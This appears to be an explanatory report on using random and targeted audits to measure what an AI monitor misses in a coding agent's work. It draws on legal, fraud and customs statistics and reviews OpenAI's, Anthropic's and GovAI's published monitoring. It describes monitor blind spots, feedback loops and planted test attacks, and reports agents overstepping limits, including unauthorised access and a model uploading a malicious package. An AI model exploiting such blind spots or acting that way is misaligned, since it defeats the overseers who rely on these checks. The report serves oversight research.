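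The lawsuits over 3M's military earplugs produced a more detailed protocol, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida adopted in *Pretrial Order No. 12* (2019). Software scored each document from 0 to 100 and learned from the reviewers' decisions. When 3M believed that more training would not help, the test was to run as follows:

1. 3M stops training the software, so that the scores no longer change.
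2. It sets the cut-off at the lowest score of any document that a reviewer has judged relevant.
3. It draws 1,750 documents at random from the unread ones below the cut-off.
4. Its reviewers read them and report what share is relevant.
5. The plaintiffs' reviewers may read the same documents without seeing 3M's verdicts.

3M also had to disclose any earlier elusion tests, so it could not run several and report only the best. A company should likewise disclose any earlier estimates of the residual rate.

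The human verdicts turned out to be the weak point. According to the same court's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020), the two sides met several times but could not agree on how many of the sampled documents were relevant. They compromised by treating 28 as relevant, but only for training a new model. If 28 was the right number, the elusion rate was 1.6%. At least 250,000 documents had scored below the cut-off, so the software would have missed roughly 4,000 relevant documents or more.

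Another order, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, also requires a test of the reviewers. It calls for random samples of 500 documents that the review found relevant, 500 that a person read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 mixed together, without being told which sample each came from. The parties then scale up the results from each sample to the size of the group it was drawn from.

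Suppose the three groups contain 100,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000 documents, and the lawyer finds 450, 10 and 40 relevant ones in the samples. The estimates are then 90,000 relevant documents that the review found, 4,000 that reviewers wrongly rejected and 20,000 that nobody read. The review therefore found about 79% of the relevant documents (90,000 of 114,000). Under the order, 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but it also matters whether the missed documents were new and important. This matters even more for AI agents, because one missed theft of customer data is worse than 50 missed formatting errors.

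The company can copy this design by having a second auditor reread some of the changes that the first auditor cleared. The same arithmetic applies, but the company may need larger samples. Bad actions are probably rarer than relevant documents are in most lawsuits, so a sample large enough to satisfy a court may contain no bad actions.

### Correcting for the auditors' errors

Disagreements like the one over the earplug documents are not unusual. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019) reports that studies have found discrepancies of up to 50% between people reviewing the same kind of material. If the company knows how often its auditors make each kind of error, it can correct the estimate.

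Let *a* be the chance that an auditor recognises a bad change, as before, and let *e* be the chance that an auditor wrongly condemns a harmless one. If the residual rate is *r*, the share of random audits that end in a verdict of "bad" is

*m* = *ar* + *e*(1 − *r*).

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*m* − *e*)/(*a* − *e*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from epidemiology. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula for AI models that grade other models' work. Errors by such a judge can badly distort a raw score. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so it would give a model a score of 30% for getting every question wrong and 90% for getting every question right.

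Suppose the company's auditors judge 26 of the year's 2,080 random cases, or 1.25%, to be bad. Without correcting for auditors' mistakes, the estimate is 123 bad changes a week outside the top 160. If auditors recognise 80% of bad changes and mistake 1% of harmless ones for bad, the corrected rate is (1.25 − 1)/(80 − 1), or 0.32%, which gives 31 bad changes a week. The weekly estimate rises to 93 if they mistake only 0.5% of harmless changes for bad ones, and falls to zero if they mistake 1.25%.

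The company will rarely know *e* that precisely. It would do better to have a second auditor check all 26 changes judged bad, which takes 13 hours a year. If eight are really bad and the check removes all the mistakes, *e* is effectively zero and the formula reduces to *m*/*a*. The corrected rate is then 8/2,080 divided by 0.8, or 0.48%, which is about 47 bad changes a week. The bound after a run of clean audits likewise becomes 3/(*an*).

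Measuring *a* is harder because it requires bad changes that the company already knows about, such as ones it planted as tests. If auditors recognise 16 of 20 such changes, the estimate of *a* is 80%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 94%. That range would put the weekly figure anywhere from 40 to 67, even before allowing for the uncertainty from having found only eight bad changes. To account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates them from human-labelled cases and gives a confidence interval for the corrected result.

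Weak auditors make the correction much less reliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) draws on an earlier result that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(*a* − *e*)². If *e* is 1%, a fall in *a* from 80% to 40% roughly quadruples the variance. The paper also warns that applying a judge's error rates measured on one model to another can introduce a large bias if the rates differ between the models.

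The company will make the same mistake if it measures *a* on obvious misconduct and applies it to the misconduct the monitor misses, which may also be harder for people to recognise. The corrected estimate also leaves out any kind of bad change that auditors never recognise.

### Running estimates in financial audits

Weighting the random draw towards suspicious cases can reduce the uncertainty without adding audits. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this for an auditor who wants to estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated, with a stated precision and confidence, while checking as few transactions by hand as possible. An AI system gives each transaction a score predicting how much of its value is wrong, and the auditor can use the method without knowing how accurate the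 scores are.

The auditor draws transactions one at a time. Each transaction's chance of being drawn next is proportional either to its value or to its value multiplied by its score. The auditor then divides each misstatement by the probability of drawing that transaction.

Suppose the only errors in the books are three invoices overstated by $10, $30 and $60, and the scores give them a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of being drawn. Dividing the error by the probability gives $100, the correct total, for any of the three, so one draw would be enough. Real scores never match the errors this well, but the closer they are to being proportional to the errors, the less the estimate varies between draws.

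The method updates its interval after each audit using imaginary bets. For each possible value of the misstated fraction, it starts with $1 and bets on each audit result at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. At fair odds, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any value for which the bets reach $20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval. The misstatements already found also set a minimum for the fraction, and treating every unaudited transaction as completely wrong sets a maximum.

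The 5% chance of error covers the whole series of bets, so the auditor may check the interval after every audit and stop once it is narrow enough. If a company instead recalculates an ordinary 95% interval every Friday and stops when it likes the answer, the chance of error is higher than 5%. The method of Shekhar and colleagues assumes a fixed set of transactions, so the company would have to apply it to a closed batch, such as last month's changes.

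In simulations, drawing by value gave narrower intervals than drawing uniformly. Using the scores as well narrowed them further when every score was within 10% of the truth. Without such a guarantee, the method has to allow for the worst possible score, and the interval can become very wide.

When scores are unreliable, Shekhar and colleagues recommend drawing the sample without them and using them only to adjust the estimate. If the sample happens to contain unusually high scores, the method can lower the estimate to compensate. It sets the size of the adjustment using earlier audits, and the adjustment shrinks towards zero if the scores are unrelated to the errors. In the simulations, the method needed fewer audits when the scores were better, and it largely ignored poor scores. These results are encouraging, though simulated transactions are an easier test than the work of a real agent.

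### How far to trust the monitor's scores in the random draw

A monitor with a blind spot can't meet the accuracy guarantee. Suppose 100 of the 9,840 changes are bad, and the company divides all 9,840 into the 840 with the highest scores and the 9,000 with the lowest. The table compares three ways to draw the 40 random audits. The middle columns give the standard deviation of the estimated number of bad changes, which measures how far a typical week's estimate is from the true number.

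| Audits in the higher and lower groups | Spread if 80 of the 100 are in the higher group | Spread if all 100 are in the lower group | Bad changes that 40 clean audits can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uniform draw | 156 | 156 | 710 |
| 20 and 20 | 109 | 211 | 1,250 |
| 36 and 4 | 216 | 472 | 4,700 |

If the scores are informative, splitting the audits evenly between the groups reduces the spread as much as doubling the number of uniform audits would. If all the bad changes are in the lower group, an even split makes the spread a third larger. Putting 36 audits in the higher group is worse than a uniform draw in both cases, because the few bad changes found in the lower group then count as 2,250 each in the estimate.

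The last column matters most to a company worried about a blind spot. Weighting the draw always weakens the guarantee from a clean run, since all the bad changes might be where the auditors looked least. The company should therefore draw uniformly if it mainly wants that guarantee. If it mainly wants a good estimate, it can give higher-scoring changes moderately more weight, provided past random audits show that bad changes tend to score higher even outside the top 160.

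### Adding AI labels to a few human audits

An AI auditor can label far more cases than people can. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a language model to label posts on a content platform, where violations are rare. It draws the posts with probabilities based on a model's scores and uses those probabilities to weight the labels. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) also uses AI labels and explains that having human experts label tens of thousands of new items in each category would cost much more.

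Using many AI labels nearly eliminates sampling error but leaves labelling error. *Calibrate Globally* calls its weighted estimate unbiased for each category "as defined by the labeling rubric", which is a narrower claim than saying the labels are right about the content. The paper also uses the AI labels as the reference for testing a cheaper method. It acknowledges that the reference and the method share any errors in those labels, so comparing the two can't reveal them. *Measuring the Prevalence* says that a language model's behaviour can drift, and calls for continued checks against human judgement.

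Suppose an AI auditor reads all 9,840 of the company's unflagged changes and judges 300 to be bad. People then audit a random 20 of those 300 and a random 20 of the 9,540 that it cleared. If they confirm that five of the first 20 are bad, the estimate is that the AI auditor caught 75 bad changes that the monitor missed. But if they find no bad changes in the other 20, there could still be more than 1,300 that both the monitor and the AI auditor passed. Only more human audits of the changes that both passed would lower that figure.

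## Updating the monitor and the split from audit results

The company can use audit verdicts to improve its monitor as well as to measure it. Every few months, the company can retrain the monitor on the latest verdicts. If the monitor is a language model, retraining may only mean adding examples or rules to its instructions. The retrained monitor's scores then determine which changes the auditors see. If every audit is targeted, the monitor is retrained only on changes that already had high scores.

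### How a monitor can look better while it misses more

Suppose the company spends all 200 weekly audits on the highest-scoring changes and retrains the monitor each quarter. The agent makes a steady 100 recognisable bad changes a week. It also makes 50 bad changes a week in the monitor's blind spot at first, and more each quarter as it takes on work that spans several files.

| Quarter | Recognisable bad changes found each week, out of 100 | Bad changes in the blind spot each week, none found | Share of audits that find something | True detection rate |
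|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 35% | 47% |
| 2 | 78 | 80 | 39% | 43% |
| 3 | 84 | 120 | 42% | 38% |
| 4 | 88 | 160 | 44% | 34% |

The company can see how many bad changes it finds and how often an audit finds one, and both figures improve every quarter. Meanwhile, the number of bad changes it misses rises from 80 a week to 172. By the end of the year, its auditors have judged 10,400 changes, and none of those was a bad change from the blind spot.

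Testing the new monitor on past audits wouldn't reveal the problem, because every bad change in those records is the recognisable kind. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for further testing.

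The company could also make the blind spot worse if it needs more harmless examples for training and gets them by labeling every unaudited change as harmless. It would then be training the monitor on 160 bad changes a week that are labeled as harmless.

Even without that mistake, retraining can go badly wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this using two types of case. In audit terms, every case is bad, but auditors never open nine in ten of them because they belong to a type the model scores low. The model has only one adjustable number, so raising its score for one type lowers its score for the other. Retraining on the audited tenth therefore pushes that number to its limit in the wrong direction. If the limit is 5, the model ends up giving the audited type a 99.3% chance of being bad and the other type 0.7%. This is a worst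 case, and the usual error may be smaller because a real monitor could learn to score both types high.

A similar loop can distort where auditors look. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled an officer who visits one of two districts each day, choosing each with probability proportional to the number of crimes logged there so far. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, almost all visits eventually go to the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting records and on luck. Visiting districts uniformly at random would reveal the true rates. Adding crimes that residents report to the records weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Customer complaints could weaken the company's loop in the same way, but only for harm that customers notice.

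Random audits break the loop because they supply examples that the monitor's scores didn't select. With 40 random audits a week, the company has about a 93% chance of finding at least one of the blind-spot changes in the first quarter. Suppose that retraining on this finding lets the monitor rank half of the blind-spot changes in the top 160. The company will then find 40 more bad changes a week in the second quarter, after giving up only about four by moving 40 audits out of targeting.

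That assumes two or three examples are enough. A written description of the fault may be enough for a language model, but a statistical model will probably need many more examples. The company should therefore search its records for similar changes and have auditors check those too.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem for an AI gate that decides which proposed actions to carry out. When the gate wrongly rejects an action, nobody sees how the action would have turned out, so the score is never corrected. The paper proposes auditing a sample of rejected actions at a rate that doesn't depend on the gate's scores, and weighting each training example by 1 over its inclusion probability.

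### Selecting insurance claims in proportion to suspicion

Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated what an insurer learns this way. Each claim has two characteristics, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which range from 0 to 1, and the chance of fraud is

1/(1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)).

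The true weights are both 1, but the insurer starts with guesses of 2 and 1. It investigates one claim at a time and updates its guesses after each.

An insurer that always takes the top-ranked claim ends up investigating only claims with both characteristics equal to 1. About 88% of these claims are fraudulent. From this rate, the insurer can infer that the weights add up to 2, but not how much each contributes. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as the true ones. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, the estimates converged to wrong values.

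The error matters when the insurer assesses claims that have only one of the two characteristics. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, it would predict fraud in 82% of claims with only the first characteristic and 62% of those with only the second, while the true figure is 73% for both.

Revelas and colleagues propose drawing claims at random, each with a chance proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. The insurer then sees claims with different combinations of characteristics and can estimate the two weights separately. In the simulations, the estimates converged to the true values.

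Revelas and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that a selection method lets the insurer learn the true effects of the characteristics if the claims it selects keep varying enough to tell those effects apart. They also assume that the insurer uses the right formula and that whether a claim is fraudulent doesn't depend on past claims. They didn't test the method on real claims, which would require a set that an insurer had chosen at random and fully investigated.

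The simulation is also far from the company's situation, because at least half of the simulated claims are fraudulent. Even the least suspicious claim therefore has more than half the selection chance of the most suspicious one. When bad actions are rare, proportional selection depends heavily on the scale of the scores. If the monitor scores 200 changes at 80 and the other 9,800 at 3, about 65% of the audits go to the low-scoring changes. If it scores those at 0.1 instead, the ranking is the same, but their share falls to about 6%. A company that wants a particular random share should set it directly.

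### Random inspections in simulated customs work

The most detailed evidence on retraining comes from customs, where a model ranks import declarations, officers inspect the goods, and the model is retrained on the results. Researchers use *exploitation* for inspecting the top-ranked goods and *exploration* for inspecting other goods to learn from the results.

*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses several years of declarations from three African countries, called M, N and T. The data cover 0.42 million imports for M (1.6% illicit), 1.93 million for N (4.1%) and 4.17 million for T (8.2%). Officers had inspected nearly all of them, so the researchers could work out what any selection rule would have found.

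The simulation started with one month of training data and retrained the model every week on the goods inspected so far. The inspection rate began at 100% and fell by ten percentage points a week to 10%, where it stayed. The simulation mainly compared targeting all the inspections with using 10% of them (1% of all imports) for exploration. The table gives the extra tax recovered as a percentage of the maximum recoverable by inspecting 10% of imports.

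| Data | All targeted | 10% random | 10% exploration, best method based on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country M | 59.6% | 61.5% | 61.8% |
| Country N | 83.2% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Country T | 15.6% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| Artificial data | 30.3% | 29.1% | 29.2% |

Exploration helped greatly in country T, where trade was changing quickly. Over five years, the mixed scheme found more than twice as much fraud as targeting alone and recovered three times the revenue. For one group of goods, a country that had not been a leading source became the main one within a few years.

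Targeting alone made its 410,949 inspections on goods from only 1,392 importers. Of the goods that it selected and the mixed scheme didn't, 5.9% were fraudulent, which is below the country's average. Of the goods that only the targeted part of the mixed scheme selected, 36.4% were fraudulent. A model that learns only from its own selections can therefore do worse than random selection on some of what it selects.

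One importer had made 59 shipments over two and a half years without being inspected, and eight of them were fraudulent. After an exploratory inspection caught one fraud, targeted inspections caught later ones. Kim and colleagues counted 1,652 importers with the same pattern. Targeting alone would have inspected 74 of them.

In the other two countries, exploration made little difference, and it slightly lowered the revenue on the artificial data, which cover only one year.

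Kim and colleagues also compared random exploration with three uncertainty-based methods, which favour goods that the model can't classify confidently and avoid picking many similar ones. Without any targeting, the best of these recovered 49.5% in country T, compared with 11.1% for random inspection. But when the methods chose only a tenth of the inspections in a mixed scheme, they beat random inspection by at most one percentage point. The researchers advise customs offices to start with a simple method.

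The argument for simple random draws is even stronger for AI audits, because uncertainty-based methods can share the monitor's blind spots. The monitor gives a low score with high confidence to a change that falls in a blind spot, so these methods are unlikely to select it. The formulas Kim and colleagues use give a case with a 3% predicted chance of fraud about a hundredth of the weight of an otherwise similar case at 50%.

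### Letting the exploration share vary

Kim and colleagues also tried exploration shares from 1% to 99%. After 120 weeks, the best share was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, built a method called ADAPT that sets the share automatically. Concept drift means a change over time in the patterns that a model has learned. Each week, ADAPT does the following:

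1. It measures how much the new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It considers exploration shares from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and keeps those within 25 percentage points of the drift score.
3. It picks one of these at random, favouring shares that have led to a better hit rate in the past. (The hit rate is the share of inspections that find fraud.)
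4. After the inspections, it compares the week's hit rate with the earlier average and updates its preferences.

Mai and colleagues tested this with random exploration and a different fraud model, and added a fourth country, C. They inspected 10% of imports in every country except M, where they inspected 2%. The next table shows average hit rates for the last six months, as percentages of the best achievable rate.

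| Country | Best fixed exploration share | Hit rate at that share | ADAPT | All targeted | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10% | 44.7% | 39.1% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| C | 20% | 29.9% | 29.8% | 26.4% | 10.2% |
| N | 0% | 87.4% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 10.0% |
| M | 0% | 96.4% | 87.0% | 96.4% | 2.3% |

In country T, targeting alone ended up no better than picking goods at random. ADAPT avoided this failure without requiring the right share to be known in advance, but in country M it lost more than nine percentage points to unnecessary exploration.

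Exploration helped most with unfamiliar traders. Among goods from new importers in country T, ADAPT secured 13.2% of the possible revenue, while targeting alone secured 1.1%. In country C after 2018, the figures were 39.5% and 34.6%.

Drift was the more useful of ADAPT's two signals. Setting the exploration share equal to the drift score did almost as well as ADAPT in every country except M. Setting the share from past hit rates alone did much worse. In country N, it achieved 52% of the best possible hit rate over the whole period, against 77% for ADAPT.

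The drift score is still a rough guide. It was about 0.2 in both C and N towards the end, but the best fixed share was 20% in one and zero in the other. It also can't detect a new kind of misconduct that looks like ordinary work in the recorded data.

No single share from these studies is safe to copy. The best share for country T was 30% in the first study and 10% in the second, which used a different model and measured hit rates instead of revenue. A company should also be wary of adjusting its split by hit rate, because hit rate doesn't reflect the value of random audits in measuring what the monitor misses.

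### What the customs results leave open

The customs data record what traders did when officers inspected nearly everything, so the simulated inspection rules could not affect the traders' behavior. If a real office cut inspections to 10%, some traders would presumably try more fraud, and others would study which goods got through. Kim and colleagues mention that adversaries may adapt, and one of their methods switches to random selection when the model performs badly, partly in case someone is manipulating it. But they can't use these data to test whether the switch works against manipulation.

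*Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* tests exploration on real data and also on a simulator in which fraudsters change their behaviour to avoid detection. Its method earned more in total than commonly used models trained offline. This is encouraging, but simulated fraudsters adapt only in ways their programmers thought of, and an AI agent might find others.

The company also can't count on random audits to retrain its monitor as quickly as they did in the customs simulations. In country T, exploration found about nine frauds a week. At the residual rate in the earlier year-long example, the company's 40 random audits find 20 bad changes a year, or about one every two and a half weeks.

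### Retraining the monitor safely

Pinterest has a monitoring arrangement much like the company's. An AI model scores borderline posts for one kind of low quality, people review those that score above a cut-off, and only a sample of the rest is audited. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *PinSieve* that naive retraining on the resulting labels can amplify the model's blind spots.

They simulated monthly retraining on six months of real data, using 50,000 examples each time, and tested each new model on the following month. Without retraining, a model that passed the lower-scoring half of the posts would miss an average of 21.7% of the bad ones. Retraining on a random selection of the stored examples reduced this to 17.7%, and retraining on a controlled mixture of representative, borderline and recent examples reduced it to 13.3%. The program accepted a mixture only if its share of bad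 posts and its spread of scores were close to those in live traffic.

Retraining that concentrated on the model's past mistakes did worse than chance. In a test on the last month, a model retrained that way would have missed 71.9% of the bad posts, compared with 50% if half the posts were passed at random and 15.6% for a model retrained on randomly selected posts. The company should therefore include plenty of ordinary changes in its training set rather than build it entirely from its monitor's worst errors.

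These results concern which labelled examples to train on, and they come from one kind of content that is probably much more common than bad agent actions. But the company can easily copy the practice of testing on later cases. Each quarter, it can have the old and new monitors score that quarter's random audits before adding those audits to the training data. With only about five bad changes in the sample, this test will detect only a large improvement or a serious failure. Gao and colleagues also run a new model alongside the old one before letting it make decisions, and keep the option of returning to the old one.

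### When to change the random share

The company should raise its random share when its past random audits no longer describe what the agent does now. A new agent model is the clearest case, but new tools or a new kind of work can have the same effect. Suppose the company replaces its agent and wants enough clean audits to put the residual rate below 0.5%. It needs 600, which takes 15 weeks at 40 a week or six weeks at 100 a week. On the invented curve, the faster schedule lowers the chance of catching a single recognisable bad change from 66% to 58% during those six weeks. That reduction is reasonable in order to learn about an unfamiliar agent nine weeks sooner, unless one such change could do severe harm.

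A new monitor is also a reason to raise the share of audits drawn at random, because it may miss things that the old one caught. The company can reduce the extra work by having the new monitor score random cases that were already audited, as long as the monitor wasn't trained on them.

The more surprising a bad change found at random is, the more reason there is to raise the share. A company that finds 20 a year will find two or more in the same week about three times a year by chance, so one such week is little reason to raise it. A kind of misconduct that the auditors have never seen before is a better reason.

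*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses a similar rule for prediction models with a limited supply of labels. The rule reserves some labels for regular checks, adds a short burst of extra ones after surprising evidence, and tests any switch to another model before keeping it. The company could likewise run 80 random audits a week for a month, then return to 40 if nothing else turns up. It can still combine the weeks in one estimate if it sets the number of audits before each week's draw and records the inclusion probabilities.

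The company may lower the share of random audits if its agent and tools have been stable for a long time and the retrained monitor now catches the kinds of misconduct that random audits used to find. The examples of countries M and N suggest that such periods can last for years. But the company also needs enough random audits that find no misconduct to rule out an intolerable rate of misconduct that the monitor still misses.

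The random share should never reach zero, even though zero was the best fixed share in two of the four countries. The researchers could tell this only because officers had inspected nearly everything. An office that relied on targeting alone could not know whether it resembled country M or country T. In country C, targeting alone did best until mid-2018 and then fell behind, so an office that had stopped random inspections because of its early results would have had no new random sample with which to detect the change.

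Old misconduct can also return. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraudsters occasionally retry old tricks to see whether the system still catches them. The method in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) keeps a minimum and a maximum probability for each selection strategy, so it can switch quickly when a different strategy becomes best.

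The minimum number of random audits should depend on how much undetected misconduct the company can accept. With only 10 random audits a week, the monitor could be missing about 57 bad changes a week even if those audits found none all year.

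## Testing the scheme and reading published monitoring records

Random audits can reveal what the monitor misses, but at 40 a week they take months to produce a usable estimate. The company can get one faster with a *planted test*, in which staff add bad changes to the agent's work and count how many the scheme finds. Because staff know which changes are bad, they can measure the detection rate directly, though only for the kinds of misconduct they thought to plant.

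### How to run a planted test

The company's test might go like this:

1. Staff write 100 bad changes and record what is wrong with each.
2. They have the monitor score these changes and note where each would have ranked among a normal week's real ones.
3. They work out each planted change's inclusion probability under the split they want to test.
4. They put some of the planted changes into the auditors' queue, unmarked, and count how many the auditors recognise.
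5. They delete the planted changes before any can do damage, and leave them out of every estimate of real misconduct.

Suppose 66 of the 100 planted changes would have ranked in the top 160. Auditors would certainly open those 66 and would have a 0.4% chance of opening each of the other 34, so the average inclusion probability is about 66%. If auditors recognise 80% of the planted changes they open, the detection rate is about 53%.

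If the staff skipped the calculation and waited for the random draw to pick up planted changes, they would have to plant about 246 for each one they could expect it to pick up. That is a lot of work to confirm a probability they set themselves. They should still send a few planted changes through the whole process, in case the software loses them between the monitor and the auditor.

Testing every split on the same set of planted changes is much better than using a fresh set for each. Suppose the true rates for two splits are 70% and 66%. Two separate tests of 100 changes would put the splits in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. With a single set, the staff need only look at the planted changes ranked 161 to 200, because those lose their guaranteed audit when the company moves 40 audits to the random draw.

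### Counting changes or campaigns

The staff also have to decide whether to count each planted change separately or to group related changes into a *campaign* and count a success if the auditors catch at least one. The table assumes that auditors recognise any planted change they open, and that the monitor scores all the changes in a campaign alike.

| What the test counts | 200 targeted audits | 160 targeted and 40 random |
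|---|---|---|
| Single recognisable changes | 70% | 66% |
| Single changes in the blind spot | 0% | 0.4% |
| Campaigns of 50 recognisable changes | 70% | 72% |
| Campaigns of 50 changes in the blind spot | 0% | 18% |

Random audits look worse in the first two rows and clearly better in the last two. If half the planted cases are recognisable and half are in the blind spot, moving to random audits lowers the overall score from 35% to 33% when staff count individual changes, but raises it from 35% to 45% when they count campaigns. A manager could get the answer they want by choosing the scoring method, so the company should settle on one before it runs the test.

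Single changes are the right unit to count when one action can do the harm, such as wiping a database or sending out customer records. In these cases, the test should count a detection only if it comes in time to stop the change. Single changes are also the right unit when auditors have to find and reverse each bad change separately.

Counting campaigns suits harm that builds up, such as when an agent weakens one safety test after another or many copies of an agent share a fault. But an auditor who repairs one weakened test and moves on has not stopped the campaign. If only half of the discoveries lead to a wider search, the 18% in the last row falls to about 10%. The test of the scheme should therefore also record whether anyone searched for similar changes after the auditor's verdict.

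A campaign score also needs a deadline. If the agent makes 50 blind-spot changes a week and the harm becomes serious after 100, the deadline is two weeks, and the random audits have a 33% chance of including at least one of these changes by then. Without a deadline, the score would approach 100% for any scheme with some random audits, because they would eventually include one of these changes.

No scoring rule makes up for a poor choice of planted changes. The share of these that the monitor misses doesn't estimate *q*, the chance that a real bad action lies in the blind spot, because the staff decided how many of each kind to write. They also can't write examples of a blind spot that nobody has discovered. Once they discover one, the company will presumably train the monitor to recognise it, and those planted changes will soon be easy to catch.

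### What GovAI found missing

OpenAI and Anthropic also run planted tests. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, looks at how both companies check the AI agents they use internally. In each company, an AI monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted (*offline monitoring*), and people review what it flags. To test the monitor, the companies construct transcripts of harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take (*synthetic attacks*) and see whether the monitor flags them. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

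It concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published information how well either system works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

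GovAI makes five recommendations to the companies:

1. Report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what fraction of synthetic attacks the whole pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how much time passes between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they fear.

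The first three fractions multiply. Suppose a company monitors 25% of some type of traffic, its pipeline sends 60% of synthetic attacks to a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of those. The company would then catch about 12% of such attacks. If it published only that its monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks, readers would greatly overestimate how many attacks the system catches.

The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow, because nobody has a large collection of real attacks to copy. A company can at least replay its own incidents. Anthropic did this in an assessment of cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its new monitors that block actions in real time caught these behaviours reliably. Its new offline monitors would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious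 package to a public software repository, but they caught the others. They would therefore still score respectably on a simple count of incidents caught. Replays are also biased, because they can include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

### OpenAI's five months of monitoring

In March 2026 OpenAI said its monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, including the agents' reasoning and tool calls, and the more severe cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports that the system had by then run for five months and processed tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for behaviour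 such as coherent scheming.

The 99.9% figure is the share the monitor reviews, and people review far less. A thousand alerts in five months is about 46 a week, and even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million, at most one trajectory in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. That is impressively few for people to review, but the number of alerts doesn't show how much misconduct there was. Some alerts came from tests, some of the others may have been false, and the number would also be low if the monitor missed a whole kind of misconduct.

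If spread evenly, the remaining 0.1% comes to about 20,000 of 20 million trajectories. It came mainly from bespoke or local setups, where agents may be doing less ordinary work, so the rate of misconduct in the monitored traffic may not apply there.

OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports was worth making, because a monitor that missed things employees had noticed would clearly be inadequate. But passing this test is weak evidence that a monitor is adequate, because employees are most likely to notice actions that break something or look outrageous, which a monitor should find easiest to detect. Suppose employees of the company in the example report 10 bad changes in a week, all of which broke something, and the monitor ranked all 10 in the top 160. If the week contained 100 recognisable bad changes and 50 in the blind spot, the top 160 still held only 66 of the 150, or 44%.

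A random sample of trajectories that the monitor passed would be a fairer test, but it could not show that serious misconduct never happens. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing wrong, the 3/*n* bound would be 0.1%, which still allows about 20,000 bad trajectories in 20 million. Random audits of this size can show that the monitor misses something fairly common. To catch rare and severe acts, OpenAI has to rely on the monitor, and outsiders have to rely on tests of it.

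The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It may share blind spots with agents built from the same model or a close relative. According to a researcher who works on the system, OpenAI also runs other monitors, including older models, over each trajectory. Cases where these monitors disagree would be good candidates for targeted audits, but they would not include anything that all the monitors miss.

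### What Anthropic's monitors read and what its staff audit

Anthropic has published more detail about coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's 186-page document, reports how much internal traffic two sets of monitors read. In the table, *output* is what the model writes, including its reasoning, and *input* is what the model was given.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share of traffic it reads |
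|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and output from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Reasoning and output with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage then filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week to Anthropic's researchers, who read them.

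The percentages in the last column are the shares of traffic that an AI monitor reads before any audit, not rates of random audit. The 50 trajectories that people read are all targeted audits, because each was selected through two automatic rounds. If the monitor scores a kind of misconduct as harmless, it won't be among the 50, whether the monitor reads 0.2% of the traffic or all of it.

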